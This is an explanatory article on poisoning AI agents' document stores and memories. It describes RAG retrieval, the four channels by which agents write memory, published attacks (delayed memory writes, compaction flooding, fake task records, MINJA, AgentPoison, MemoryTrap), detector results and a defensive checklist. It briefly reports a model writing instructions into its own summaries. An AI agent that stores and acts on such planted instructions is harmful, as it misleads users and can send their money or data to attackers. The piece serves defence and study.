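# Poisoned documents in AI agents' memory and knowledge stores: how they steer behaviour and how to detect them

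## What a retrieval store is and what it means to poison one

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order. The model can draw only on its training and its context, the text it processes before producing each output. Many agents therefore look up information in text stored outside the model. A retrieval store is any collection that an agent searches in this way, such as a company's document base or the agent's own notes on past work, and each piece of text in it is an entry. Poisoning a store means planting an entry that changes what the agent later says or does. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the entry may take effect long after it was planted.

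### How an entry reaches the model

The usual arrangement goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first cuts documents into short passages, and each passage becomes an entry. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, worked with Wikipedia articles cut into about 2.68 million passages of roughly 100 words. An encoder, a smaller model trained for the job, then turns every entry into an embedding: a list of numbers that stands for the text's meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a query comes in, an encoder turns that into an embedding too, and a program called the retriever compares it with the embeddings in the store. A common yardstick is cosine similarity:

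cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

Here q is the query's embedding and e is the entry's. The term q · e is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If q is pictured as an arrow, |q| is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The retriever copies the k highest-scoring entries, known as the top-k, into the model's context next to the query.

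Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an office agent gets the query "Where do we buy printer paper?" and the query's embedding is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The store holds three entries.

| Entry | Embedding | Length | q · e | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last order of printer paper, from supplier A | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
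| Where the office keeps spare toner | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 16 | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Opening hours on Fridays | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 9 | 9/25 = 0.36 |

With k = 2, the model receives the paper order and the toner note. Now someone adds a fourth entry, a note that paper orders go to supplier B, with the embedding (2, 2, 1) and length 3. Its score is 14/15, or 0.93. That puts it second, behind the genuine paper order, which is enough to replace the toner note. The model then receives two entries that name different suppliers. The score does not depend on who wrote an entry, when they wrote it, or whether it is true.

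Some retrievers skip the division by length and rank entries by q · e alone. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found these retrievers particularly vulnerable to poisoning, because skipping the division gives an attacker more room to optimise a text.

### Document bases and agent memory

A document base and an agent's memory can run on the same software. They differ mostly in where their text comes from. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes classical RAG as drawing on static outside sources, whereas agent memory grows out of the agent's interactions with its environment and keeps changing. The survey concedes that the line has blurred. Some document systems now update themselves continually, and researchers often test "memory" systems on ordinary questions about long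 documents. For someone guarding a store, the useful distinction is who writes to it. People or web crawlers fill a document base, while an agent writes its own memory, partly from web pages, emails and tool outputs that strangers control.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory records past tasks and their outcomes, so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, which the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. In the office example, these might be a spending limit, a record that supplier A delivered on time, and the steps for placing an order. Hu and colleagues instead count procedures as a form of experience and add working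 memory, the scratch space for a task in progress. Treating procedures as a separate category is more useful for security because they directly govern what the agent executes, which is why Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory the higher-impact target.

An agent can load its memory without a similarity search. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool, while Hermes loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) at the start of every session. A planted entry in Hermes's memory therefore doesn't need to rank highly in a search to reach the model.

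### Poisoning, prompt injection and training-data poisoning

When retrieval ranks entries, a planted entry must meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The entry must rank in the top k for the query the attacker is targeting, and once in the context it must lead the model to the output the attacker wants. The note about supplier B met the retrieval condition with its score of 0.93. Whether it meets the generation condition depends on whether the model relies on it over the record of the last order.

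Prompt injection, the better-known attack, slips instructions into text that a model is about to process, such as a web page an agent opens, and works only while that text is in the context. Dash and colleagues contrast this with memory poisoning, which needs only one successful write. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia as saying that prompt injection typically wears off when the conversation ends, while a planted fact can resurface weeks later in an exchange that doesn't involve the attacker.

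The two attacks can overlap, since an injected instruction can plant a false memory. Cisco researchers found a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and named it MemoryTrap. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by OWASP, a community project that lists software security risks, describes the attack. A developer copied a software project and let the agent help. The agent suggested installing missing packages, and the developer approved. Malicious text then reached the agent's persistent memory, where it could influence later sessions in other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which weakened the attack path the researchers had found.

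Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, and the altered behaviour then resides in the model's parameters. Poisoning a store leaves the model and the retriever unchanged. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) made this distinction early on in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications also separates "data and model poisoning" from "vector and embedding weaknesses", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The distinction matters most during clean-up, because an operator can delete a bad entry from a store, provided they can find it and whatever the agent has copied from it, but cannot delete a bad training example from a finished model.

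### A wrong answer and a changed action

In a recurring example from Zou and colleagues, a user asks an assistant who runs OpenAI, and a planted passage leads it to reply "Tim Cook". The harm is a false answer, which the user may or may not notice. Dash and colleagues describe a different kind of case, in which an agent processes a web page and stores, as if it were the user's own preference, that the user likes to skip two-factor verification. In later sessions the agent leaves out the check, and because nobody asked a question, there is no answer for the user to doubt.

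The skipped check is an example of steering, meaning a change in the action, tool, supplier or procedure an agent chooses. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) draw the same contrast in *Poisoned Playbooks* between "answer-centric" and "action-oriented" poisoning, and they observed action-oriented poisoning in agents that hunt for software vulnerabilities. When a planted write-up succeeded, the agent not only repeated its false claim but also abandoned the correct line of attack or argued that a genuine vulnerability could be ignored. Park and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments measured wrong answers, so the percentages from those experiments are at best a rough guide to how easily an entry can steer an agent.

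### From search models to agent memory

Researchers score attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless the reader knows that goal, which has changed over the years.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues studied an attack they called corpus poisoning, which targets the models behind search. They counted it as successful for a query if at least one planted passage appeared among the top 20 results. The passages read unnaturally, but they did not need to persuade anyone. Against Contriever, an especially vulnerable retriever, fifty passages built from a set of general-knowledge questions succeeded for more than 94% of queries about financial documents and on an online forum. Against three other retrievers, fifty passages succeeded for 19% to 34% of the general-knowledge queries.

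In PoisonedRAG (2024), Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to the target question, a stricter test than whether the planted text was retrieved. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions, their attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and 97% on Natural Questions, a widely used question set. That result became the field's reference point, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The retriever also returned five texts, as Korn notes, so the planted ones could fill every slot and leave the model no other text to compare them with.

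Later measurements are lower and vary widely. Zhang and colleagues re-ran the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions. When they added many more correct texts on the target questions to the store, the rate fell to 11%. Korn planted one text per question and had the retriever return ten, using a stronger attack in which the planted text also claims that the correct sources are out of date. A plain RAG system gave the attacker's answer 83% of the time, an agent that could search again did so 46% of the time, and a "recursive" design, which uses code to work through a much larger body of text, did so 27% of the time. The recursive design typically had about 2,600 passages alongside the planted one, so dilution may explain part of its advantage.

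Korn also planted ordinary false passages, with no tricks to help them rank. The retriever returned these for about 61.5% of questions. The plain system gave the false answer to 33% of all questions, and to 52% of those where the passage was among the ten retrieved. The agent that could search again adopted the false answer only 17% of the time.

Work on poisoning agents' own memories began in 2024 with attacks such as AgentPoison. Demonstrations against commercial products followed, including one against Google's Gemini in 2025. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from over 100 researchers and practitioners. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, its entry ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", covers poisoned memory, RAG and embeddings, so it includes document bases too. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario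 (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite the Gemini attack as their example and insist that the listed risks are not theoretical.

### Counting attacks and detections

An attack on memory can fail at one more step, because the agent has to write the entry before it can retrieve it. Dash and colleagues therefore report two rates. Their attack success rate measures only how often the malicious instruction was stored. The second rate measures how often a stored instruction shaped the agent's response in a later session. Averaged over the types of attack they tried, Hermes stored 67% of the instructions and followed 65% of those it stored, while OpenClaw stored 34% and followed 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both steps, about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the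 same model, so the gap comes from how they write and load memory.

Evaluating a detector also takes two numbers. Recall is the share of poisoned entries that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless entries that it flags. Neither is informative alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags every harmless entry. Dash and colleagues ran four unmodified prompt-injection detectors on the texts from their memory attacks and on harmless texts. The best, PromptArmor, had a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 1%. The worst, DataFilter, had a recall of 23% and a false positive rate of 53%.

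Poisoned entries are likely to be rare, so even a 1% false positive rate can mean that most flagged entries are harmless. In a store of 100,000 entries, ten of them poisoned, a detector with PromptArmor's rates would flag about seven of the ten, along with some 1,000 harmless entries. Someone would have to go through them all to find the seven.

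## How planted text gets into the store

Ten bad entries among 100,000 are faster to find if you know how they could have got there. A write path is any route by which text becomes a stored entry, and an attacker can use the ones described here without breaking into the system. Some are obvious, such as the folder from which a company loads its handbooks. Others are side effects of ordinary work. When an agent checks an inbox and saves a note of what it found to its memory, part of the note's wording comes from whoever sent the emails. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes such writes during automatic inbox monitoring, with no user present. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also includes messages from other agents among the entry points.

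### Four ways an agent writes its own memory

Dash and colleagues identified four channels through which agents write long-term memory, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines the entry's content. The channel does not depend on what carries the text, so the same email could reach memory through any of the four.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content |
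|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Any text the agent processes, under a rule in the system prompt to save useful things | The model's judgement of what fits the rule |
| Summary, or compaction | The context fills up, or the session ends | The summary prompt and the model's summarising |
| Saved procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement that the task is worth repeating |

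The explicit channel lets users ask an agent to remember facts about them, such as that they are vegetarian. However, the model receives the user's words, web pages and tool output as one continuous text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and material to read. An instruction buried in a web page can therefore have the same effect as one from the user. In a delayed variant, the planted instruction is to save the memory only after the user gives an everyday reply such as "yes", so that the user seems to have asked for it.

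An attacker doesn't need to command an agent to save text if the agent already has a standing policy of saving information. OpenClaw's system prompt, for instance, asks the agent to save relevant or important information and lets the model decide what qualifies, so an attacker only has to write something that looks worth saving. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering one's password at a certain address as standard practice. They also describe a fake record of a past task, formatted like the agent's own records, in which one step fetches a file from the attacker's server.

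Compaction replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that recurs in different words is more likely to end up in the summary. Outside text also counts towards the length limit, so a long document can trigger compaction while the planted claim is still in the context. The usual summary prompts contain no instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart, so the summary can omit where a claim came from.

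Unwanted instructions can get into a summary without an attacker. According to Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an unreleased model had occasionally written instructions into its own summaries during training. The model ignored the blatant ones in its next context, including an order to disregard developer messages. But it followed one that set a 30-word limit and banned tools, which looked like a normal task constraint, and so it gave a short refusal to a medical research task. OpenAI described the behaviour as extremely rare and found no cases in the final training run.

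In the fourth channel, the agent saves the steps of a finished task as a procedure, a feature that Hermes has and OpenClaw lacks. Hermes may do this after an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simply a success. If a planted document introduced one of the steps, the agent saves that step with the rest, and nothing inspects the procedure before it goes into memory. Hermes also revises its procedures as it uses them. Dash and colleagues argue that this can entrench a bad step, because every run without an error counts in its favour and later steps may come to depend on its output. They infer this from the design, since their tests followed each entry into only one later session.

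Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) observe in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that agents with long-term memory currently tend to retain every interaction. Such an agent stores everything that enters a session, including any planted text.

### How often the text is stored

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure the channels. It contains 3,240 attack cases, 600 for each of five types of attack and 240 for saved procedures, along with 2,997 harmless cases. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running scripts. In each attack case, the agent does a task that brings the planted text into its context. After the session, a second model checks the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then receives a related query in a new session, to test whether the stored instruction affects its response. Both agents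 ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with default settings.

The overall storage rate was 34% for OpenClaw and 67% for Hermes, but rates of both storage and later influence varied widely by type of attack. In the table below, the "influenced" columns count only cases in which the agent had stored the text.

| Type of planted text | OpenClaw stored | OpenClaw influenced | Hermes stored | Hermes influenced |
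|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Step slipped into a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

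Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts in which a plausible fact got through both steps, about 27% on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap in storage to Hermes's freer policy on what to save and to its low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which outside text easily reaches. The gap in influence arises because Hermes loads its memory automatically. These design choices help an agent with long tasks, and an operator who restricts them gives up some of that help.

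The results come from a single model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers supplied the planted text in a labelled block rather than letting the agent fetch it, and they told the agent to treat it as untrusted. Real deliveries could therefore succeed more often or less often. Hermes still stored two-thirds of the texts overall, which suggests that a warning in the prompt gives little protection.

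*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, keeps the agent constant and changes the memory software. It adds planted text to the end of one tool result in the first of a series of tasks and tracks that text through five open-source memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, four systems stored the text in 98% to 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and drops some of the rest. These rates are higher than MPBench's, and differences in method probably account for much of the gap. MemoryDojo passes a record of every session to the memory system and counts the planted text as stored even if only a fragment survives.

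In these tests, the agents stored the planted text far more often than they acted on it, carrying out the attacker's aim in only 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. Four systems still stored the text in more than 95% of runs, but the agents now carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even a low rate per task can affect many runs. On Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, 45% of runs contained at least one affected task.

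Yang and colleagues also found that when an agent retrieves a planted entry and acts on it, the record of that task may put the same instruction back into memory as a new entry. The researchers kept retrieved text out of the session records to prevent plain recopying, but copies or rewritten versions still appeared in all five systems. In the first set of runs, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that returned planted text included at least one of these copies or rewritten versions. An operator who closes the original write path therefore still has to deal with the entries the agent has since written.

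### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

MPBench leaves out memories that several users share. Shared memories are common because they give agents more examples to learn from, but they also mean that an attacker can be another user. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack named MINJA, in which the attacker only sends queries and reads the replies. The attacker tries to make the agent swap one thing for another, for instance to answer a question about one patient from a different patient's records. The attacker's queries contain a false reason for the swap, which the agent includes in its own reasoning. The memory then stores the query and the reasoning as an example for similar future queries.

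Dong and colleagues tried MINJA on a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent working with two hospital databases. They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the attacker's reasoning in reply to the attacker. On average 98.2% of injections succeeded, with more than 95% on every dataset. The health-record and question-answering agents save every record, so a successful injection was enough to get the reasoning stored. The shopping agent saves only purchases that satisfied the user, but this does little to stop an attacker, who is the user in this case. Other users' queries about the chosen subject then produced the swap 76.8% of the time, ranging from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for one version of the shopping agent.

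In these tests, the health-record agent's memory started with only four records, and the other agents' memories started empty. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-record agent with different starting memories (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

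The attack also succeeded more often when the agent retrieved more records. With the genuine records still present and four attack queries instead of two, Sunil and colleagues raised the number retrieved from three to ten, and success rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% with Llama. Retrieving more records gave the planted ones more chances to be included, much as a larger k does in a document search.

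This was a small study, with one pair of patients, one target query and 50 wordings of the false reason. Its retriever also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A planted record that mentions a second patient number ranks poorly by edit distance but might rank higher with embeddings, so the 0% figure in particular may not hold for other retrievers.

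Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of harmless queries. Raising it from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one hospital database, but the success rate stayed above 80% on the other and in the shop. Their harmless queries never mentioned the targeted subject, whereas two of the six records in the later study did. Correct material on the same subject seems to protect better than a larger amount of unrelated material, which fits what Zhang and colleagues saw when they added correct texts to a document base. A newly installed agent has little such material, and even an old one may have none on a subject that rarely comes up.

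### What filters catch on the way in

One defence is to screen text before the agent stores it. PromptArmor, the best detector Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks with visible commands or other strong signals, but only 43% of those that read as ordinary facts, past tasks or procedures. PromptArmor uses a model with 70 billion parameters, so limited model capacity probably doesn't explain the misses. The plausible texts contain nothing that looks like an attack, and the detector cannot check whether the company's network works as the document describes.

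Retraining on memory-poisoning examples helped two detectors catch more of the plausible texts. PIGuard, a much smaller model, went from catching 18% of them to 47%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. CommandSans went from 28% to 43%, and its false positive rate fell from 45% to about 9%. Adapting PromptArmor barely changed its detection rate on plausible texts and lowered its rate on the more obvious attacks from 84% to 74%. No detector, before or after these changes, caught half of the plausible texts.

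A detector given narrow instructions can work very well in the setting they were written for but fail in another. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for claims that one patient's data had moved to another's file, and it flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on one hospital database. With the same instruction, it flagged none of the 135 attack queries on the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of those 135, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital database.

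Sunil and colleagues had a model help score each candidate entry for trustworthiness before storage. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, so the memory contained no attacks but also no useful entries. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the top score. Of those 82, 54 were attacks, so the model's confidence was a poor substitute for evidence about where a claim came from.

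Checking entries one at a time can also miss false information that is split across several entries. Gao and colleagues describe a false deployment address that reaches memory in three statements: that there are two environments, that the newer one is faster, and that it has a particular address. Each would pass as routine, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together.

### Cases from real products

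*Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (Microsoft, 2026) provides the main evidence of real-world use. Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over a 60-day period and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already typed in, to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, some in health and finance. Companies can add the buttons with ready-made tools marketed as a way to get cited by AI.

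Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many assistants stored the recommendation or how many users got different advice as a result. It notes that the effect varied between products and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier. The finding still matters for an inventory of attack routes because the planted instruction arrives as the user's own message. A system that treats web pages as untrusted but user messages as trusted would let it through. MPBench's attackers couldn't use this route.

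The other cases are demonstrations by security researchers. Rehberger (2025), in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, used the delayed command against Google's Gemini. As a safeguard, Gemini generally didn't call sensitive tools, apparently including the one that writes memory, while processing untrusted material. Rehberger uploaded a document whose hidden text made the memory write depend on the user's next reply. When the user answered an innocuous question, Gemini was responding to the user instead of processing the document, so it saved the false details. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something, so an attentive user had a chance to catch it.

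In *When AI Remembers Too Much*, the security group Unit 42 (2025) planted text through compaction instead. Its researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, which summarises each session and can keep the summaries for up to 365 days. A user asked the assistant to read a web page, and the page's hidden instructions ended up in the summary, but the reply to the user showed nothing unusual. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and quietly sent the details to an outside server. The researchers had left Bedrock's protective filters off. Amazon replied that switching them on stops this attack, and Unit 42 agrees that they mitigate it.

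MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code, belongs to none of the four channels. Habler and Chang of Cisco describe how a software package's installation script wrote directly to the agent's memory files on disk, so the model never decided to save anything. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt. The script also altered a hook, a small program that runs before every prompt, and changed the user's command-line settings to turn memory back on if the user had switched it off. In the demonstration, the agent then recommended storing a secret key in shared source code.

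Besides describing Anthropic's fix, Cisco reports that the company treats the machine's user, and any script running under that user's account, as fully trusted and expects users to vet the packages they install. Operators who accept this division of responsibility need to protect the files directly, because a filter on the model's own writes would not detect text that a script adds.

A later Unit 42 investigation of Amazon's AgentCore found that attackers could also plant text through an agent's permissions. A starter toolkit let each new agent read and change the memories of every other agent in the same account. An attacker who had taken over one agent needed the identifier of the target's memory, but could find it in the target's software image, which the same permissions let them download. Amazon has since added a warning that these default permissions are for development and testing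 and are unsuitable for production.

### Checklist for the inventory

An inventory is safer if it starts with every place from which text reaches the model's context and works backwards to the people and programs that can change that text. Starting from the agent's "remember" function would miss the Claude Code and AgentCore paths.

1. List all stores and files that the agent searches or loads, including memory files, saved procedures and summaries. OWASP's account of MemoryTrap adds hooks and local configuration files, since these can shape the agent's behaviour just as memory does.
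2. For each one, write down which accounts, programs and other agents have permission to change it. Look for permissions that cover a whole account or home directory, and remember that installation scripts usually run with the user's rights.
3. Trace every source that feeds the document base to the people who can edit the original. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* (2026) passes on a list of carriers from the security firm Forcepoint that includes support tickets, email footers, chat messages, knowledge-base articles and PDFs with hidden text. A reputable website may also carry comments from strangers.
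4. Find out whether the agent will save something because a document told it to, and whether it asks the user first. Check delayed commands and links that open with a prompt already typed in. Microsoft suggests searching email and click logs for links to AI assistants whose text contains words such as "remember" or "trusted source".
5. Copy out the exact wording of any standing policy on what to save. "Anything relevant" permits almost everything.
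6. Record when compaction runs, whether web pages and tool outputs go into the summary, and whether anyone can read the summary afterwards.
7. Note whether the agent can create or revise procedures without approval, and whether it saves finished tasks automatically. If it saves only successful ones, note who decides what counts as success.
8. Mark every store that more than one user or agent shares. Habler warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that a poisoned entry rarely stays in the conversation where it began and may pass to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task.
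9. Mark the jobs that run unattended, such as inbox monitoring, because no user is there to notice a "memory saved" message.
10. Check the list against the running system. Put a harmless, recognisable sentence into each source, have the agent do a normal task, and search all the stores once the session has ended. Search for the meaning as well as the wording, since a summary may have rephrased it. If the sentence turns up somewhere unexpected, the inventory is missing a write path.

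## How a retrieved entry changes what the agent does

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into three stages (writing, retrieval and use), and an attack can fail at any of them. The memory software may rewrite the text and lose the harmful part. If the text is stored intact, it may never rank high enough to be retrieved. If it is retrieved, the agent may ignore it, reject it or give more weight to something else in its context.

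The share of attempts that succeed is therefore a product of three rates:

P(steered) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate counts only the attempts that survived the stage before.

### An invoice agent, step by step

Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. One supplier, Harlow Paper, has a bank account ending in 4471. An attacker posing as Harlow emails the company to say that Harlow has changed banks and its new account ends in 9026. The agent checks the inbox overnight and saves the notice as a fact about Harlow.

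Three weeks later a genuine invoice for £420 arrives, and the agent searches its memory for how to pay Harlow Paper. The query's embedding is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3.

| Entry | Embedding | Length | q · e | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: Harlow has changed banks, new account ends in 9026 | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | 20 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Harlow's contract, account ends in 4471 | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 19 | 19/21 = 0.90 |
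| Last payment to Harlow, sent to 4471 | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Rule: phone the supplier before paying into a new account | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| Delivery times for office furniture | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 10 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The agent retrieves the top three entries. Before the attack, those were the contract, the last payment and the rule about phoning. The planted entry now ranks first and pushes the rule down to fourth, so the model never receives the one entry that would have stopped the payment. The two older records don't contradict the planted one, since they would look the same if the supplier had really changed banks. The agent follows a sensible plan of finding the supplier's current account and paying the invoice, and sends £420 to the attacker.

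Now suppose the attacker sends the same email to 100 companies with similar agents. If 60 agents store the notice (60%), 45 of those retrieve it when an invoice arrives (75%), and 18 of those pay the wrong account (40%), the attack succeeds at 18% of the companies, the product of the three rates. A defence that halves any one of the rates would protect nine of those 18 companies.

The names of published measures can mislead readers about which stage they cover. Dash and colleagues, for instance, call their influence rate "retrieval success rate". Yang and colleagues use the same name for the share of all later tasks in which the agent retrieved planted text. That share includes tasks in runs that never stored the text, so multiplying it by their storage rate would count storage failures twice. With the memory system Mem0, the agent retrieved planted text in 57% of later tasks and acted on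 it in 14% of those, which gives the overall rate of 8% without multiplying by the storage rate.

### Four kinds of steering entry

In the invoice case, an otherwise correct plan relies on a false fact. The agent uses its normal payment tool at the normal time, and only the account number is wrong. A log that lists only which tools the agent called would show nothing unusual, so an auditor also needs the arguments of each call. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used false memories to make models answer questions wrongly. In an agent, the same kind of false memory can lead to a wrong payment detail or file path.

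A false user preference changes which option the agent picks, or adds a step the user didn't ask for. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that leads an agent to falsely record that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address.

A fake record of past success influences the agent by example, so it doesn't have to contain an instruction. If the record describes a job that succeeded after someone skipped a check, the agent may skip that check too.

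A saved procedure leaves the agent the least room for judgement. There is little direct evidence on procedures, and most of it comes from Dash and colleagues' tests of Hermes.

### Planted records of past work

In *AgentPoison*, the best-known early experiment, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used fake examples to attack a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent. They planted 20 entries among the driving agent's 23,000 past experiences, four among the question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and two among the health-record agent's 700 tasks. Each entry paired a short trigger phrase with an example of the harmful action, such as a sudden stop.

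The researchers chose the trigger so that any query containing it would be embedded in a small region far from ordinary queries. The planted entries contain the same trigger and lie in the same region, so they become the query's nearest neighbours. Queries without the trigger land elsewhere, and the agents' accuracy on those fell by less than 1% on average. The attack depends on someone getting the trigger into the user's request. The researchers also had access to the encoder when they chose the trigger, although triggers chosen for one encoder often worked on others.

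On average, the agents retrieved only planted examples in 81.2% of triggered queries. When this happened, they produced the target action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all test cases. The abstract reports an average success rate of "> 80%", which matches only the retrieval figure.

The final figure is also higher than the product of the first two rates, about 48%, so something other than the planned chain must have contributed. The clearest example is the health-record agent running on Llama 3, which took the target action in only 8% to 22% of successful retrievals, yet the researchers recorded the final harm in 66% to 69% of cases. That agent got only about a third of its tasks right without any attack, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of the recorded harm.

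*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that uses no trigger. It targeted a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The agent read a document that looked like ordinary project notes and ran the code inside, which built a memory of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound practice and 10 described shortcuts, such as skipping validation or uploading data to an outside server. The ten shortcut records were tagged as validated and safe.

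Srivastava and He then tried 12 everyday requests. The agent retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 of them (48%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent combined the top three results of a keyword search with the top three of an embedding search, so a planted record needed to rank highly in only one of them. The researchers conclude that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they report figures only for retrieval, not for how often the agent skipped a check or uploaded a file. They wrote the records and the requests by hand, and several requests concerned the same chores as the planted records.

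### Overriding the choice of tool

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the agent's actions. They took 36 tools from each of two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and made a safe and a risky version of each tool. The agent's memory contained an instruction to prefer the risky version. The researchers started a fresh session before giving the agent an ordinary task, to rule out influence from the earlier conversation.

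With poisoned memories, the three models tested (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) used the risky tool in 97% to 100% of tasks. They never used it with no memory or with harmless memories. A related attack, designed to change the order of steps, succeeded in 53% to 69% of tasks. For instance, it could move an audit to after the transfer it was meant to check.

These rates are close to a worst case. The entry was a direct and relevant instruction presented as a preference, and the standard system prompt included a sentence telling the agent to put stored preferences ahead of its default guidelines. But removing that sentence made surprisingly little difference. GPT-5 mini and Claude still chose the risky tool 94% of the time, and Gemini always did. Labelling the risky tool as harmful didn't help either. When the store also held 100 harmless entries, the rates stayed between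 92% and 100%.

Summarising text before saving it reduced the share of attempts that left the instruction in memory from nearly all to between 61% and 64%. Whenever the instruction survived, every model still followed it.

Xu and colleagues also tried correcting the agent in conversation after it had used the risky tool. In every trial, the agent used that tool again on later tasks, because the correction left the planted entry in place. A user who makes such a correction may reasonably think it fixed the problem.

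### Sleeper memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete measurement of all three stages. It studies "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user, and the memory has no effect until a relevant task comes up. The attacker can influence the document but can't see the memory or take part in later conversations.

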